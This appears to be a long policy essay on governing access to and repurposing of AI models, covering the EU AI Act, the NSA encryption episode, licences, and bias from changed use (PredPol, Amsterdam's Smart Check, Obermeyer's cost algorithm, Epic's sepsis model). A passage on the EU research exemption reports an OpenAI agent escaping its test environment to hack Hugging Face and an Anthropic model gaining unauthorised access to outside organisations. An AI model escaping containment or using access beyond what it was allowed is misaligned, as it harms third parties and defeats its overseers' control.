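The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, including biological risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

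GovAI's October 2026 report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice specifies how they can comply, but methods and reporting formats differ so much that evaluations are hard to compare. Evaluations have also focused on the version ordinary customers get, with less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes.

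That finding matters for access because regulators may know least about the most capable versions. Trusted-access programmes have fewer and better-known users, so they aren't necessarily dangerous. But a developer can't show that vetting users makes up for weaker filters unless it evaluates the two together. GovAI puts such evaluations first among its five priorities.

The European duties concern how a developer manages risk, so a scientist whom OpenAI turned away could not appeal under them. They also cover only general-purpose models, so they would not apply to Sorrel even without the Act's exemption for research.

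Britain has no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with the developers, and binding British rules on genetic modification cover laboratory work, not software. China has enforceable laws on both AI and biotechnology. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for high-risk and medium-risk biotechnology research, and its 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for certain public services. The AI rules exempt organisations that don't offer a service to the public in China, so they probably don't cover a model that a laboratory builds for its own research.

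Each of these systems applies only within its own borders. A file that is lawful to post in one country can be downloaded in all the others, so a national rule can effectively control access only to hosted models, or to data and weights that nobody has published anywhere.

### The NSA and the encryption findings

In cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, a government with expertise recently stepped in without published rules. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

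Accounts differ on what the National Security Agency (NSA) then asked for. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency asked the two companies to pause such research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it's unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The denial doesn't settle much, because an agency could say this and still have asked for a pause in one narrow field.

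Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December announced no pause. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those methods by mid-2027.

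The NSA does very well on expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and deal with an encryption crisis. It has no product to sell, but it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has an interest in weaknesses that only it and two companies know about. The test of independence should therefore cover both institutional and commercial interests.

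The agency does badly on the tests of openness. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He still considers the handling of the encryption findings sensible, and it may well have been, since defenders got a warning before any known attack. But one good result doesn't show that the next refusal will be justified, and outsiders can't check decisions made in secret.

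Secrecy also caused public confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the NSA urged an immediate acceleration of the move to new encryption and, on the same day, said jointly with two other offices that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Cryptocurrencies plunged, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was. Officials could have explained more without revealing the mathematics, as the joint statement did three days later.

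*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, and she welcomes coordination with security agencies. But people trust a code because experts have failed for years to break it, so she thinks less research would leave everyone relying on codes with undiscovered flaws. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of companies.

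The episode gives her second argument some support. Two rival companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could. But both used unreleased models that few others can match, so a pause might still have gained time. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work, but the risk of theft is a reason for better security, which a company can provide without stopping the research.

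Her argument is less persuasive in biology. Engineers can replace a weak code with a stronger existing one, even if it takes years, but nobody can replace the human immune system. A mathematical proof also needs no samples or laboratory, whereas new functional data on dangerous viruses are hard to replace, so the case for restriction is weaker for codes than for these data.

The companies' new safeguards may be a bigger problem for her side than the pause would be. A university cryptographer testing a widely used code makes much the same requests as a criminal trying to break it. If the models start refusing both, the people whose testing makes codes trustworthy will need some form of trusted access, which is not mentioned in the joint statement.

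### Company, state or shared control

The debate is over who sets the criteria for access and who makes the final decision when a developer and an applicant disagree. Hardly anyone wants a single body to do everything. Government review would still need developers to operate the controls, and even Goldwasser wants security agencies to be told about dangerous findings.

Supporters of company control think the company that runs a model will judge risks better and act sooner than any outsider. They would have to reconsider if outside reviewers examined a company's past access applications and found that it had often rejected honest scientists or approved people it should have refused. The external auditors that companies have promised to hire could check this using the companies' records, but only if the auditors' contracts cover refusals as well as safety controls.

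Others want the state to decide. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for government review of new models in place of voluntary consultation, perhaps through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for high-end national security risks. But government review could cause delays, and a government can't control what is released in other countries. The case for giving a panel charge of models would be much weaker if the similar new American research panel regularly missed its 90-day target, or if freely downloadable equivalents tended to appear abroad within a few months of a refusal.

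Yassif and the Nuclear Threat Initiative favor shared control, and their framework gives separate tasks to funders, developers and governments. CEPI's platform would partly test this approach. Supporters of shared control are counting on several bodies to reach consistent answers quickly enough to be useful in an outbreak. It could fail if each body assumes that another has done the checking, as happened with Sorrel.

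Shared control has the strongest case under the six tests, provided that someone has the final say. A developer or platform would grant and suspend access under criteria set by a public authority, and could suspend a user immediately. An independent panel would then have to confirm the suspension within a fixed number of days or restore access. Applicants who were refused access could appeal to the same panel. Small tools that their makers plan to release openly have no host to control access, so the funder would have to settle the question of access in the grant.

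A fairly cheap experiment could test all three positions. Researchers could write a few hundred mock applications, some from honest but unusual laboratories and some from impostors with good paperwork, and send the same set to company reviewers, a shared platform such as CEPI's and a government panel. If the company reviewers refused the fewest honest laboratories and approved the fewest impostors, the case for outside control would rest on fairness alone. If the shared platform took six months to respond, its supporters would have to explain how it could work in an epidemic.

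## What repurposing is and who answers for it

The company that turned Sorrel into a score for hospital patients would probably have passed any check of whether a user was legitimate, because it had a medical purpose and meant no harm. Its mistake was to use the model for something nobody had tested.

That makes the score a clear case of repurposing, which depends more on what the developers tested than on what they hoped for. A laboratory may always have wanted its model to help patients one day, but that doesn't show how accurate the model is for that use. Repurposing is not wrong in itself. Doctors often find that an old drug works against a new disease, and they usually run new trials before relying on it.

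### Misuse, fine-tuning, reuse and function creep

Misuse depends on the user's aim. Someone who wanted a virus that evades vaccines could use Sorrel exactly as its makers tested it, so a rule about repurposing would not stop them. The company's patient score is a new use with no bad intent, so it is repurposing but not misuse. The researchers who turned a drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules in 2022 would have been misusing the model as well as repurposing it if they had meant harm.

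Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, changes the weights but not necessarily the purpose. A laboratory that updates Sorrel with this year's sequences of the same virus has fine-tuned it for its original job. The health agency that used the company's score to rank districts changed the purpose but not the weights. EU law treats the two separately. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold for general-purpose models, under which someone who modifies a model using about a third of the computing that trained the original may become the provider of a new one. An adjustment that turned a research model into a tool for pricing insurance could use too little computing to reach that threshold.

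In ordinary reuse, someone else does what the developers did, as when another group runs Sorrel on the same virus to check the published results. The hardest change to spot is function creep, where a system's purpose widens gradually. A hospital might first use the patient score to decide who gets a reminder letter, then who gets an early appointment, and eventually who can safely wait. Because each step looks small beside the previous one, the hospital should compare every new use with the one that was tested.

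### How a use can change

A use can change in its task, population, setting, stakes, or the people it affects. Three hypothetical cases show why all five matter.

| | Hospital model sold as a product | Volunteers' model used by an insurer | Published model adopted by a welfare agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original use | Predicting, from one hospital's old records, which patients would deteriorate | Predicting heart disease so that doctors can treat it early | Estimating how many households in a region will fall into long-term poverty |
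| New task | Same | Same | Deciding which claims to investigate |
| New population | Patients at other hospitals | Applicants for life insurance | People who claim benefits |
| New setting | A busy ward | A pricing department | A benefits office |
| New stakes | A missed warning can be fatal | A higher premium or a refusal | Delay or loss of income |
| Who is affected | Patients whose nurses rely on the warnings | Applicants, possibly including the volunteers | Claimants, who may not know about the model |

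The hospital model counts as repurposed even though its task stays the same. Other hospitals treat different patients and keep their records differently, and a technically correct warning may come too late to help on a ward. The seller can largely fix these problems by testing the model at the hospitals that buy it.

The main objection to the insurer's use of the model is that the volunteers gave their data to help people get treatment, and the insurer uses what the model learned to charge people like them higher premiums. This objection would remain even if testing showed that the model predicts heart disease as well for the insurer as it did for the doctors, so a definition of repurposing based only on accuracy would miss it.

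The welfare agency's use of the model differs in almost every respect from that of the researchers who published it. A model can estimate the number of poor households in a region quite well while being wrong about many individual households, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total. The researchers may never learn that the agency is using their model.

### When the EU's research exemption ends

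The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on moving a model out of research. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the parts that make it usable, such as an interface. Most of the relevant duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service. Some fall on the deployer, who uses a system in their work.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads "sole" strictly, so a model that also had a commercial purpose would not qualify. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading by keeping other systems within the Act even if people use them for research. Sorrel would qualify for as long as its makers used it only to study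 vaccine strains.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model, including a commercial one, until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which considers health care, warns that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred. A hospital that compares a model's warnings with old records is still developing the model, but one that shows the warnings to nurses on a ward may be testing it in real-world conditions.

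Placing on the market means making something available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, including use by its developer. It is unclear whether a scientist who posts a model online has done either. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that the scientific exemption covers putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, so the Act could apply to an ordinary upload to a public repository.

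Wernick and Meding argue that a university giving away a model may still be engaged in commercial activity, because under EU product law the term is interpreted broadly and case by case, and even a non-profit organisation can qualify. They are right that the text leaves scientists exposed, but the practical danger to a laboratory like Sorrel's seems small. The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. A file of weights for virus research is not a system, and its stated purpose does not make it high-risk in the Act's sense, which refers to listed uses and products and is unrelated to the biosecurity risk levels. The laboratory would be in a weaker position if it added a web page where doctors could enter a patient's details.

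The exemption has clearly ended by the time the company sells its score to hospitals. The company built a system and put it on the market, so it is the provider, whatever the laboratory's position was.

### How someone else becomes the provider

Article 25 covers systems that are already on the market or in service. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, someone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

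1. They put their own name or trademark on it.
2. They modify it substantially and it remains high-risk.
3. They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Repurposing falls under the last of these. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that applying a system in a new context can move it into a higher legal category. The Act's high-risk uses include judging eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and pricing life and health insurance. A welfare agency that used a published forecasting tool to decide individual claims could therefore become its provider. The agency would then have to manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the data behind it, show that it is accurate, and keep records.

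Sorrel's regional agency is a harder case, because it ranks districts and makes no decision about any named person. The list refers to the eligibility of individuals, so the agency could argue that the list doesn't cover its use. But a district ranking could delay a pensioner's vaccine by a month, much as a decision about that person could.

When the role of provider passes to someone else, the first provider is no longer responsible for that system but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty to help is probably the most useful part of Article 25, since Sorrel's makers knew that few of their volunteers were over sixty and the agency did not.

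But the duty has large gaps. A first provider owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A laboratory can therefore protect itself with one sentence forbidding high-risk uses, and a company that ignores the sentence has no right to information that might have led it to stop. A laboratory that stayed within the research exemption was never a provider, so it doesn't owe this help either. Article 25 also requires a written agreement on information between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but it exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

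### What applies now

None of these transfers is binding yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main sections of the high-risk chapter, including Article 25, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
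| Duties on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as welfare decisions and insurance pricing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products, such as many medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects beyond those dates, because a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before its deadline can generally keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new duties, provided the design does not change significantly. This gives an insurer planning to adopt a health model a reason to do so before the deadline. The omnibus refers to changes in design, so it is arguable whether a system keeps this exemption if its use changes but its design does not.

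People harmed in the meantime can't rely on a special compensation law either, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation to settle who is responsible along the chain from developer to user. For now, a patient would have to use general product-liability law or national rules on negligence. Data-protection, medical-device and anti-discrimination laws still apply to the company selling Sorrel's score.

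### The dispute over companies' own testing

In October 2026, a dispute over the research exemption involved much larger models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

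Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the arguments Euronews gathered. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but said the Office could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

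The Commission's position has not been entirely consistent. In September it told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Soares also reports that Brussels has acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report on an earlier escape in May. If that report was required, the Act presumably covered the test in which the escape occurred.

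The wording of Article 2(8) supports Scannell on the test itself. His case is weaker if the company was already using the model. Pistillo points out that developers often use models internally for months before release, and that this may count as putting them into service. A model that staff rely on for daily work is hard to describe as merely under development. Pistillo also draws on EU chemicals law, which treats scientific research more leniently partly because it takes place under controlled conditions. That comparison concerns the exemption for pure science and would not bind a court, but the reasoning also applies here, because a test that broke into another company's computers was evidently not well controlled.

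The outcome could matter to laboratories much smaller than OpenAI. If the Commission prevails, the exemption could end when a model has effects outside the laboratory, even if nobody has sold or released it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

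### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 25, so responsibility for a repurposed model depends on the field of use. In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether software is a medical device largely by its intended use, and it treats the seller's marketing as evidence of that use. This is why the company calls its patient score a planning aid. Health insurers generally can't charge an individual more for being ill, but life insurers can, so a heart-disease model could be profitable for a life insurer even if it is useless to a health insurer.

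American law is clearer than the EU's in one respect about models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The summer's incidents have also led to action under older laws. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. Neither route requires anyone to decide whether a model had left the research stage.

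Britain also relies on existing regulators. Its medical-device rules depend on the maker's intended purpose, much as the EU's do, and its data-protection law limits how organisations may reuse personal data they collected for another purpose. But no British statute makes a welfare agency the legal provider of a model because it changed the model's purpose. For models trained on patient records, the most specific limits on later use may be in a contract with whoever controls the records.

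### Licences that restrict use

A licence can limit how people use a model as well as whom they share it with. The licence for BLOOM, a large open-weight language model released in 2022, bars a list of uses, including interpreting medical results, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to keep the restrictions. Sorrel's licence disclaimed liability but did not limit how people could use the model.

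Wernick and Meding suggest wording for scientists worried about the AI Act. They advise researchers to publish a model rather than a complete system, state that they are sharing it only for scientific research and not for high-risk purposes, limit access to research uses, and make each person who downloads it agree that any other use changes its intended purpose. They caution that the legal strength of such terms needs further study, and that the terms fit general-purpose models badly and fail where a model poses obvious risks to health, safety or rights.

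These terms protect the researcher more than the patient. A doctoral student is unlikely to learn what software an insurer uses, let alone sue over it. People affected by the model's errors usually haven't signed the licence and may have no right to enforce it. A research-only licence can also block uses that almost everyone would welcome. A public health laboratory that wants to check its vaccine stocks against a new variant is arguably providing a service rather than doing research, so a careful lawyer might tell it not to use Sorrel.

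Licences are still worth having because respectable companies read them. A hospital's lawyers may block the purchase of a product built on a model whose licence forbids clinical use. A list of specific uses that require new testing would deter those buyers without excluding the public laboratory.

### Conditions on models trained on health data

Whoever controls a model's training data has more power over its reuse than the author of its licence. HIC runs a secure environment for health data at the University of Dundee. Its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* requires a researcher who wants to bring in a trained model to show a licence that covers the intended use and evidence that HIC may lawfully host the data the model was trained on. Moving a model between two projects inside the environment takes two requests, one to leave the first project and one to enter the second. HIC may reassess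 a project's governance if its plans for AI change partway through.

A researcher who wants to take a model out faces more checks. HIC's experts attack the model to see whether they can recover patients' records from it, and assume the worst case when judging the result. HIC also checks the ethical and data-protection arrangements, may require a contract if a third party is involved, and can refuse to release the model.

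This is a stronger control than a licence because someone reviews the model before it leaves and can refuse to release it. But the technical tests concern privacy, so a heart-disease model that reveals nothing about any volunteer could pass them and still be well suited to an insurer's purposes. After release, only the contract restricts the model's use. For models with obvious commercial uses beyond the original research, data controllers could offer only hosted access, which would let them see a change of purpose as it happened.

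### Purpose limitation for models

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, have proposed a rule that would apply without any contract. Under the principle of purpose limitation in European data-protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose can't later use them for an incompatible one. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024) and later work, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that AI has opened a gap in this principle, because a trained model or an anonymised dataset may contain no personal data. Its holder can then reuse it freely, for instance to score insurance applicants or screen job candidates.

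Scientific research widens the gap because data-protection law generally treats it as compatible with the purpose for which the data were first collected. Researchers can therefore lawfully train a model on a hospital's records, and the model can then pass to a company that could never have obtained the records. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose closing this route by requiring whoever trains a model to define its purpose in advance, and by restricting its use to that purpose.

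The proposal handles the insurer's case better than the alternatives. It doesn't depend on whether the model is accurate, whether the insurer signed anything, or whether the researchers can afford a lawyer. It also accounts for harm to people who never supplied any data, since the insurer scores applicants who were not among the volunteers.

Its main difficulty is how to word the purpose. "Selecting strains for next winter's vaccine" would stop the company, but also a laboratory that wanted to use Sorrel to test antibody treatments. "Biomedical research and health care" would allow nearly everything that went wrong. The purpose is even harder to word for foundation models, because their makers build them for uses nobody has thought of yet. It would also be hard to enforce once the weights were public.

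A strict rule would therefore damage science. A more workable rule would let users change a model's purpose if they recorded the change and retested the model, but would ban a short list of transfers, such as using a model trained on volunteers' health data to price insurance. It could start with models trained on health records, because these already have a data controller who could keep the list.

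### Do the original researchers remain responsible?

All these rules leave open how much blame the people who made the model deserve. The argument that they remain responsible for later harm has three premises:

1. They could have foreseen the harmful use.
2. They could have prevented it.
3. They benefited from releasing the model.

The researchers in Sorrel's laboratory could have guessed that someone would try to use a model of antibody protection to judge how well protected individual people are, even if they could not have predicted a regional agency with a fleet of mobile clinics. They also knew who was missing from their sample. *Questions to consider in key stages of AI and machine learning* (Franzke, 2020), which is guidance for internet researchers, asks scientists to consider how third parties might use their work in systems that make decisions about people. It also asks up to what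 point of reuse it is appropriate to hold a researcher responsible, and leaves the answer to researchers and their ethics boards. A reasonable answer would hold researchers responsible for the kinds of use that a competent colleague would have expected, without requiring them to imagine the details.

A model's makers control how it is used before release, but mostly lose that control afterwards. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes models as "machine-like things that can be repurposed and deployed by onlookers". Shevlane adds that publishing at a conference gives authors a right to be cited but no say over how others apply their work. Sorrel's makers are therefore responsible for deciding to post the weights and for what they wrote alongside them. It would be unfair to blame them for the company's sale a year later, because they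 had no means of stopping it.

However, losing control is not a complete excuse. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it is enough to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether regulators should look at what the provider did to prevent it. Sorrel's makers gave up control deliberately, and a warning about older people would have taken one paragraph.

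Benefit is the weakest premise for holding the student responsible. The student gained a publication and perhaps a job, but the company earned the money. If benefiting were enough to make someone responsible, every group that cited Sorrel would share the blame. Benefit does support a smaller duty for people who build careers on a model, who can fairly be expected to correct its description when they learn of a fault and to answer users' questions.

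Defenders of the researchers usually reply that only the deployer knows the setting. The agency knew which districts had many pensioners, what else it could have used to rank the districts, and what would happen to people who waited, and no laboratory could have assessed any of that. Making scientists answer for every setting would also discourage them from publishing, and the most conscientious would probably stop first.

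This is a good reason to hold the agency responsible for its decision, but it doesn't excuse the others. The agency couldn't know that the score was unreliable for older people unless someone told it or it checked. The laboratory knew who its volunteers were, the company knew whose clinic records it had added, and the agency knew whom it served. The company deserves most of the blame because it chose the new task, advertised figures from the old one, and had the money and customers to run a proper test. The laboratory should have published its volunteers' ages. The agency could have measured antibodies in a few hundred older residents before deciding where to send the first clinic.

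## How a change of use produces bias and harm

Bias here means a systematic difference between groups in a model's errors or in the treatment that results from those errors. The patient score built on Sorrel produced both kinds of difference for older people.

An inaccurate model is not necessarily biased. A score that is wrong about a third of patients in every age group, for example, is equally inaccurate across ages. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tested models that write reports on chest X-rays and found that several had small gaps between demographic groups but wrote much weaker reports than the best models. It warns that a uniformly weak model can look fair while being of little clinical use. A model that is right 95% of the time can still be biased if most of its mistakes fall on one group.

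Whether a model counts as biased also depends on which errors one measures. Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to select benefit applications for investigation. The figures below are for its first version and come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that persuaded the city to run tests on its data.

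| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model can look biased against non-Dutch applicants, but judged by how often its flags were wrong, it looks biased against Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports explains that if two groups actually differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure will widen it on another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that it wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That seems reasonable when investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, but it is a value judgement that testing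 could not have settled.

### Four mechanisms

Developers test a model on particular people and against a particular measure of success. A new use can make those tests a poor guide to the model's effects in four ways.

The new population may differ from the one the model was trained on. Sorrel's training data included few people over sixty, whose immune systems often respond more weakly to vaccines, so its errors about them tended to go in the same direction.

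A model's output may also be a poor proxy for what the new user cares about. Sorrel predicts how well antibodies recognise a virus, but a patient's protection also depends on other parts of the immune system. This limitation matters more to a hospital deciding whether one patient is safe than to a laboratory comparing virus strains.

A threshold turns a score into a decision, and whoever sets it weighs missed cases against false alarms. A laboratory looking for promising molecules can set a low threshold because a false alarm leads only to another experiment. If a benefits office kept a threshold that low, it would investigate a person for each false alarm.

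Finally, a model's outputs can shape the data that people collect next. If mobile clinics go first to the top-ranked districts, they bring back blood results from those districts. The company would then train its next version with the least data on the pensioners whom the current one misses.

Any of these mechanisms can make a model worse for everyone. They produce bias when the damage falls unevenly.

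### The same test at 20% and at 2%

Using a model on a new population can cause problems even if the model works exactly as well as before. Suppose a test flags 90% of the people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Its makers tried it in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the condition. A public service then uses it on the general population, where 2% do.

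| For every 1,000 people | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (90% of them) | 180 | 18 |
| People without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| All alarms | 260 | 116 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are far fewer real cases to find. The supplier can truthfully go on advertising 90%.

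If the condition is an incorrect benefit claim, 98 of the 116 people the service investigates have done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable when an alarm leads to a reminder letter, but not when it stops someone's payments. The service could raise the threshold, which would reduce false alarms but miss more of the 20 real cases, or it could check independently before acting on any alarm. To choose sensibly, it has to estimate how common the condition is among its own clients before it buys the test.

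The two columns could also describe two neighbourhoods in one city. The test would be equally sensitive and specific in both, but a person flagged in the neighbourhood with the lower rate would be much more likely to be innocent.

### From aftershocks to burglaries

The American company PredPol sold police forces a model adapted from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, and a burglary seems to raise the chance of another nearby soon afterwards. The model used the date, time, place and type of past crimes to mark boxes 150 metres square where it predicted more crime.

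This was true repurposing, since the model moved from earthquakes to human behaviour, but its developers fitted it to crime data and tested it in the new role, so it has better evidence behind it than most repurposed models. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, describes a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 days, officers were randomly given a map drawn by either the algorithm or a crime analyst, and did not know which they had. Patrols that followed the algorithm reduced burglaries and car crime by an average of 7.4% per thousand minutes of patrol time, compared with patrols that followed the analysts.

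In a later audit, published in 2021, Gizmodo and The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, examined predictions for 38 cities and found that they disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police there in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent.

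The low rate in Plainfield mostly reflects how few crimes were reported there. The software made about 80 predictions a day, but the town's worst day in the period had 22 reported crimes of any type, so most predictions would have been wrong however good the model was. The low rate doesn't contradict the Los Angeles trial, which compared the algorithm with analysts in a much larger city. It also doesn't show that residents were harmed, because Plainfield's officials said they had never used the predictions to direct patrols.

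PredPol is also the usual example of a model whose outputs shape its later data. Officers patrolled the areas the model flagged, and any new crimes they found there were added to its data. This feedback loop is plausible, particularly for offences that come to light only when an officer is present, but the audits did not measure it. Differences in how often people call the police could also explain the skewed maps. The Markup cites a 2012 government report in which Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report a crime than white and better-off ones. That difference alone could bring patrols to their neighbourhoods, even if officers added no records themselves.

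Los Angeles no longer has a contract for PredPol's crime-prediction software. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers, said it had not bought any of the crime-prediction code.

### Health costs as a measure of need

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. But because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, and the software rated them as less in need.

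Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward everyone whose score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

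An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the software predicted costs equally well for both groups (*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, 2025). The bias appears only when someone compares the score with illness. This comparison need not take much data. The same study presents a method for choosing a less biased target and applies it to this problem with the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

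The product's stated goal was always to find patients with complex needs, although people often cite it as an example of repurposing. Its makers had instead repurposed the data, by treating insurance claims as a record of how ill people were. A welfare agency or hospital that used a cost forecast to measure need would be making the same mistake with a finished model.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the finding comes from one algorithm at one medical centre. The exact percentages may well differ elsewhere, but the mechanism is probably the same, because any health system that spends less on one group than on another with the same illnesses will produce misleading cost data.

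### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, kills quickly, so hospitals want early warning of it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score. Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals, but hundreds of hospitals adopted this one. Although the task stayed the same, this was repurposing because most of the patients and wards were not in the training data.

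In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of an Epic model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares their results with Epic's, using a measure called the AUROC. This is the chance that a model gives a random patient who has the condition a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

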